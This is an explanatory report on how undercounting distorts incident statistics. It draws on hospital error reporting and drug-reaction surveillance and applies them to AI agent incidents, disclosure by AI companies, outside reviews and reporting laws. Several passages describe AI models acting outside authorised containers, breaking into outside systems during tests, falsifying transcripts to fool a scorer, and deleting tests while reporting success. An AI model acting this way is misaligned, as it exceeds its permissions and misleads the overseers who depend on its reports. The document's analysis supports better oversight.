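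The tool also deliberately excludes psychological harm and, as far as possible, harm from treatment that staff failed to give. For example, it counts a stroke from brain bleeding caused by a blood thinner, but not one that happened because nobody treated the patient's high blood pressure.

A study of agents that compared staff reports with transcripts would likewise miss any run that left no transcript. Finding harm that appears in neither source requires another method, such as direct observation or the follow-up sampling described earlier.

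### Why the better nursing units had more recorded errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, joined a Harvard team measuring drug errors in hospitals. She surveyed staff in eight nursing units about leadership and teamwork, while trained investigators counted the errors. She expected the better-run units to have fewer errors.

She found the opposite. Units whose members rated their nurse manager and unit more highly had more detected errors, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which summarizes her 1996 paper. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the gap between the best and worst units was more than tenfold.

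Edmondson reasoned that a detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to reveal them. The investigators read charts but also relied on what nurses told them. Suppose one unit makes 40 errors and reveals half of them, while another makes 80 and reveals one in 40. The first unit would have 20 detected errors and the second only two, although the second made twice as many errors.

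To test this explanation, Edmondson had another researcher observe and interview staff without telling him the error counts or her hypothesis. Nurses in the two units with the most reported mistakes said it was normal to document mistakes and that they weren't afraid to tell the manager.

This is good evidence that error counts can rank units in the wrong order, but weaker evidence that the open units were safer, since there were only eight units and nobody knew how many errors each had really made. To find out, a hospital could review random charts from every unit and compare the harm they show with the number of reports. If reports rise while harm per chart stays level or falls, the staff have probably become more open. Companies could review random samples of each team's agent runs in the same way before praising a team for having few agent incidents.

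### Drug reactions and the missing 94%

After a drug goes on sale, regulators learn about many of its side effects from spontaneous reports, which doctors, pharmacists and patients send in when they suspect a reaction. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had measured how many reactions go unreported. Each study compared the reports with a more intensive search, such as a review of hospital records. The median share of unreported reactions was 94%.

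For serious reactions, the median underreporting rate fell to 80% in general practice but was 95% in hospitals. In 19 studies that each examined a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

Hazell and Shakir's median describes a typical study and can't serve as a correction factor for a new drug. If doctors report 6% of reactions, as the median implies, 100 reports would mean about 1,700 reactions. But in the middle half of the studies, the share of reactions that went unreported ranged from 82% to 98%, so the same 100 reports could mean from about 560 to 5,000 reactions, and a quarter of the studies fell above that range.

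Lack of knowledge seems to be a large part of the problem. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had strongly linked underreporting to professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Common reasons were believing that only serious reactions need reporting and habitually putting the report off.

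### What happens when a drug is in the news

Publicity can greatly increase reporting. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed its inactive ingredients. New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in the previous 30 years. In the 18 months after the change, amid heavy media coverage, it received about 1,400, so the yearly rate rose roughly 2,000-fold. Tests showed that the tablets still contained the right amount of the active ingredient. Kate Faasse and colleagues later found that reports of specific symptoms rose after television coverage mentioned them.

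Many of the patients probably did feel ill. Some may have reacted to the change in formula or needed a different dose, and others may have developed symptoms because they expected them. But many must also have had ordinary complaints, such as tiredness, that they would never have reported before the news coverage.

Official warnings don't always have this effect. In 2014 Keith Hoffman and colleagues examined US reports before and after safety alerts from the Food and Drug Administration and found little sign that reporting generally surged afterward. Reporting also often peaks about two years after a drug's launch, a pattern analysts call the Weber effect.

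AI incidents may follow news coverage in a similar way, since Anthropic searched its past tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

### Looking for signals without a denominator

A regulator may have 30 reports of liver injury from a drug without knowing how many people took it or how many injuries went unreported. That isn't enough to calculate a risk. Analysts instead ask whether liver injury makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports, a method called disproportionality analysis. Here is an invented example:

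| | Liver injury | Other reactions | Share with liver injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 3% |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{30/1{,}000}{1{,}000/100{,}000} = 3$$

A widely used rule from Britain, published in 2001, treats a pair of drug and reaction as a possible signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a statistical test suggests that the difference isn't due to chance. Someone then reads the individual reports. Another common measure, the reporting odds ratio, compares odds instead of shares:

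$$\text{ROR} = \frac{30 \times 99{,}000}{970 \times 1{,}000} \approx 3.1$$

These ratios can survive heavy underreporting. If doctors report only half as many of drug X's reactions of every kind, both numbers in its row halve and neither ratio changes. If doctors report only half of all liver injuries, whatever the drug, both numbers in the liver column halve and the odds ratio still doesn't change. The odds ratio becomes biased only when the loss affects the particular combination of drug and reaction:

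$$\text{observed ROR} = \text{true ROR} \times \frac{r_{XL}\; r_{OO}}{r_{XO}\; r_{OL}}$$

Each r is the share of reactions that people report. The first letter of its label is X for drug X or O for other drugs, and the second is L for liver injury or O for other reactions. Several changes could distort the example:

| Change | Drug X: liver reports out of all reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 1,000 | 3.0 |
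| Doctors report half as many of X's reactions | 15 of 500 | 3.0 |
| News coverage doubles reports of liver injury from X | 60 of 1,030 | 5.8 |
| X causes half as many other reactions | 30 of 515 | 5.8 |
| Doctors blame two-thirds of X's reported liver injuries on existing disease | 10 of 980 | 1.0 |
| News about another drug adds 2,000 liver reports | 30 of 1,000 | 1.0 |

The ratio rises to 5.8 when X causes fewer reactions of other kinds, so a safer drug can look worse. In the last row, X is unchanged, but the extra reports raise the comparison share from 1% to 2.9%, and the signal disappears. Analysts call this masking, and they can look for it by removing the heavily reported drug and recalculating the ratio.

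Underreporting is a problem even when it is spread evenly, because it leaves fewer reports to work with. If a drug causes 20 liver injuries and doctors report 6% of them, the regulator can expect about one report. The chance of receiving the three reports that the British rule requires is only 12%.

Public databases of AI incidents also lack denominators, so the method could help there. If unauthorised deletions made up 30% of the reports about one agent and 10% of the reports about other agents, someone should read those reports. A company with a reliable count of its own runs should calculate a rate instead, because a disproportionality ratio can't show whether an agent misbehaves often.

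### Remedies that raised reporting in trials

The largest gains have come from training people face to face. In a trial in northern Portugal, published in 2006, Adolfo Figueiras and colleagues randomly assigned groups of doctors to an hour-long session about drug reactions or to no training. The trained doctors reported reactions at about ten times the rate of the untrained doctors. Reports of serious reactions rose about sevenfold, and reports of unexpected ones about 30-fold.

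Even after the tenfold rise, reporting remained low because it had started from a very low level. The training added about 90 reports a year for every 1,000 doctors, which brought the total to roughly one report a year for every ten doctors. Their patients must have had far more reactions than that. The effect was strongest in the first four months and then faded.

Maria Teresa Herdeiro and colleagues ran a similar trial with Portuguese pharmacists and found a nearly sixfold increase in reporting. In a later trial they compared workshops with telephone calls. Over 20 months, the workshops raised reporting about fourfold, while the calls had no clear effect.

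Cheaper measures have had smaller effects. In a Swedish randomised trial, information letters to primary care units did not clearly increase the number of reports, but they did improve the reports' quality. Another Swedish study offered a lottery ticket for each report in one region, and reporting there rose by about 60% from the year before. That study was not randomised, and paying for reports could encourage trivial ones.

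None of these trials measured what share of all reactions doctors reported afterwards, because the researchers counted reports but did not search patients' records for unreported reactions. A company that trained its engineers to report agent incidents could measure the equivalent share by reviewing a random sample of runs before and after the training. It should also repeat the training and mark the dates on any chart of incidents, so that nobody mistakes a rise in reporting for a rise in misbehaviour, or the later decline in reporting for an improvement in safety.

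## What AI companies report about their own agents

An incident that leaves a usable record enters public statistics only if the company finds and discloses it. In the made-up fleet, 20 of the 100 bad runs left a record. If staff find 10 of those and the company discloses 3, the public learns of 3% of the bad runs. Better logging alone won't change what the company chooses to publish.

Staff can notice an incident and still not escalate it. According to a letter from US congressman Greg Casar (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May 2026. The team did not escalate this, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack almost two months later.

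### A registry of 487 public cases

*The Agent Incident Registry* (September 2026) collects public cases in which AI agents caused harm or someone demonstrated that they could. It searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. It found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. Each record needed a source that could be opened and a word-for-word quotation from it. The registry set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support.

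| How the case came to light | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the vendor or described by it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Actual harm occurred in 38% of the records, but that figure mostly reflects who publishes what. If researchers published another 285 vulnerabilities and demonstrations with the same five cases of harm, the share would fall to 24% without any agent becoming safer. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, none of them with actual harm, and leaving it out raises the share in that analysis from 24% to 31%.

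The researchers therefore say that their counts don't estimate how often agents fail or how risky any vendor is. They can't calculate a failure rate because they don't know how many agents are in use or how many runs those agents complete. Vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes appear more often, and people seldom report a safeguard that worked. The researchers also can't use capture–recapture to estimate the number of unreported failures from the overlap between sources, because the sources are neither independent nor random.

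The second row of the table suggests that near misses are missing, since only five of the 92 failures without an attacker caused no harm. In aviation, near misses far outnumber accidents, and the same is presumably true for agents, for example when one deletes the wrong file but there is a backup, or when a permission check blocks what it attempts. Usually only the company knows about such cases, and they hardly ever reach the registry. The researchers declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. That could affect which cases they look for, but it gives them no obvious reason to leave out near misses.

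### What METR could see and what it could publish

An outside reviewer can sometimes see incidents that a company has found but not published. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that part of the report for METR in October, and their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

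The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding such examples can be reasonable, because a list of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it. But it left people who read only the public version too confident in the monitoring.

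The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they could test Anthropic's reasoning but couldn't check its incident counts against the raw logs. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

In a March review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In January, an early version of the model had got into an outside organisation's systems during a test, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. Because the incident didn't happen in public use, it doesn't contradict what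 METR wrote, but it makes the lack of known incidents less reassuring. METR had also found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment missed, and suspected that there was more.

METR's access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says that Anthropic can't veto publication of the staff's risk analysis. But Anthropic can still withhold evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

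METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is a considerable improvement, because readers can tell if evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned. METR has also disagreed with the company despite its closer access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

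*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. These are strong objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker grounds for dismissing its published findings, since several of them are unflattering to Anthropic. Anthropic's power to revoke that authority is probably the most serious problem, because a company is most likely to use it when there is something bad to find.

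### Congress asks for the logs

On 10 August 2026, Casar and 21 other members of Congress asked Anthropic to publish the logs of the three incidents it had disclosed in July (Casar, 2026). They also asked how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, and how many of those events Anthropic had disclosed to a government body, an affected party or the public. Dividing the second number by the first would give Anthropic's disclosure rate for the events it had detected.

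Anthropic replied on 24 August. In his letter of 2 September, Casar called the reply insufficient because Anthropic had not released the logs, had not fully answered most of the questions, and had not addressed the one about internal use at all. He gave the company until 15 September. He also wrote that, without the logs, nobody outside the company could test Anthropic's assurance that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. He made the same complaint about unreleased logs to OpenAI, also on 2 September.

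Anthropic had disclosed the three incidents itself, a week after it began looking for them. On 31 August, it attributed them, along with the incident in AISI's tests, to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it was analysing the incidents in depth, planned an independent review by METR, and would share more in the coming weeks. In a longer assessment published on 9 September, it added the January incident and said it had notified everyone affected. That answered Casar's question about whether the three incidents were the only ones. But an account of four incidents in security tests is much narrower than a yearly count for internal use.

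Anthropic also retreated from its earlier description of the incidents, according to a criticism by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin relayed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company had told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The wording can affect a company's reported misbehaviour rate, because the company may leave out incidents it classifies as "misconfiguration".

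Even so, publishing the full logs might be a mistake, because they probably contain details of the victims' systems and working methods of attack. A regulator with a confidential copy could test Anthropic's claims without that risk, but the members asked for public release.

### Who must report what, and how fast

Three laws will require companies to report some incidents without waiting for a letter.

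| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
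| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Only SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, fully applies today. The RAISE Act, which New York amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in July along with the logging duties, so it will have little practical effect before December 2027.

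The laws cover a narrow range of events. A serious incident under Article 73 is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Deleting a test and reporting success would not qualify, and most coding agents aren't high-risk systems in the first place.

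California's SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, and the most relevant to missing logs, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's amended definitions closely follow California's.

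Anthropic's four incidents probably wouldn't have met any of these definitions. Nobody was hurt, and the models were attacking what they had been told was a simulation and weren't deceiving Anthropic. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face attack come closer, but lawyers could dispute whether fooling an automated scorer that OpenAI didn't set up counts as subverting OpenAI's monitoring.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is less well known but may matter more to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Both companies have signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. The code sets a five-day limit for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack. That could cover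 an attack like the one on Hugging Face, although it is less clear how the duty applies to unreleased models.

### Could anyone find an unreported incident?

All these deadlines depend on when the company learns of an incident. If the January incident had qualified under a 72-hour rule, Anthropic could have reported it in August, about seven months after it happened, and still met the deadline. A company with a weak monitor detects fewer incidents, so it has fewer to report and is less likely to miss a deadline.

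Someone else is most likely to discover an unreported incident under Article 73. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also inform the authorities if they identify a serious incident. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, and the authorities can demand the system's logs. These measures should work fairly well when an incident harms someone outside the company. They won't help if the provider is the only user, or if the harmed person doesn't know an AI system was involved.

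California's law relies more heavily on the developer. Members of the public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but they are unlikely to know about a model that deceived its developer on the developer's own computers. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the office has no duty to check these summaries against transcripts. Outsiders are probably most likely to learn of such an incident from an employee who speaks up.

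New York will have much the same problem, because the RAISE Act doesn't require anyone to read a sample of runs. The state's new office can compare developers' reports, and a company that reports nothing for years while similar companies report often would look suspicious. But the office couldn't easily tell whether a developer was safe or just wasn't looking for problems.

### What aviation and medicine would add

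In aviation, pilots send reports to NASA to keep them from the agency that can punish them. California's arrangement is a little similar, because companies report to the Office of Emergency Services while the attorney general seeks penalties. But the office may pass reports on to other agencies, and the company files the report rather than the person who made the mistake. An engineer who finds an unlogged run still has to persuade the company to report it.

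Legal protection for that engineer is patchy. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who disclose serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Someone who runs agents on a computing cluster may not qualify. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, while the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own. None of these laws gives limited protection to people who report their own honest mistakes, the feature that made aviation reporting attractive.

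There is no independent sample of raw records from AI companies comparable to the random hospital charts that the US health department's inspectors reviewed. An outside body could draw runs at random from a company's scheduler, as in the anchor-stream method, and check how many of the runs in which an agent misbehaved were already on the company's internal incident list.

Random sampling wouldn't work for the rarest and worst events. Anthropic's first review found about one affected run in 23,500, and a random sample of 2,000 runs would include an affected one only about 8% of the time. For such events, the outside body would do better to start from network logs or complaints from outsiders, then check whether the company had already recorded each event.

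Government-run tests are currently the closest thing to an independent sample. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. AISI ran the tests, kept the records and published a report, so the public didn't have to rely on Anthropic to disclose either count. The rate applies to one task with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

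### Does disclosure punish candid companies?

A company that searches carefully and publishes everything it finds can appear to have more incidents than a worse company that does neither, just as the more open nursing units had more recorded errors. If customers and politicians react to the count, the first company has a reason to search less thoroughly next year.

Companies that look for and disclose their own incidents seem to attract some scrutiny that other companies avoid. METR's 44 incidents drew heavily on Anthropic's own reports. The Next Web's headline about 133 million chats without bioweapon filters concerned a gap that Anthropic had found and published itself. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) is addressed to two companies that had disclosed incidents. A company that never searched its old test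 transcripts would have had nothing to disclose and might not have received a letter.

Candid companies are penalised when readers compare raw incident counts, and publishing less makthose comparisons worse. Treating a company's silence as a clean record is the same mistake as counting missing runs as safe on a dashboard. If readers instead ask how many runs a company searched, how it found each incident and how long that took, a candid company benefits from its openness. Casar's second letter partly supports this. Most of it concerns what Anthropic withheld, but Casar also criticises the company for what it disclosed, such as the fact that the earliest of the July incidents went undetected for three months.

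Legal duties to report could reduce the penalty further, because competitors would have to disclose their bad news too. California keeps individual incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. This protects candid companies from headlines, but it also keeps customers from learning which company had the incidents. A better system would probably keep the details confidential but publish how many runs each company searched and what share of the incidents in an independent sample it had already found. A company could then improve its figures by searching more thoroughly.
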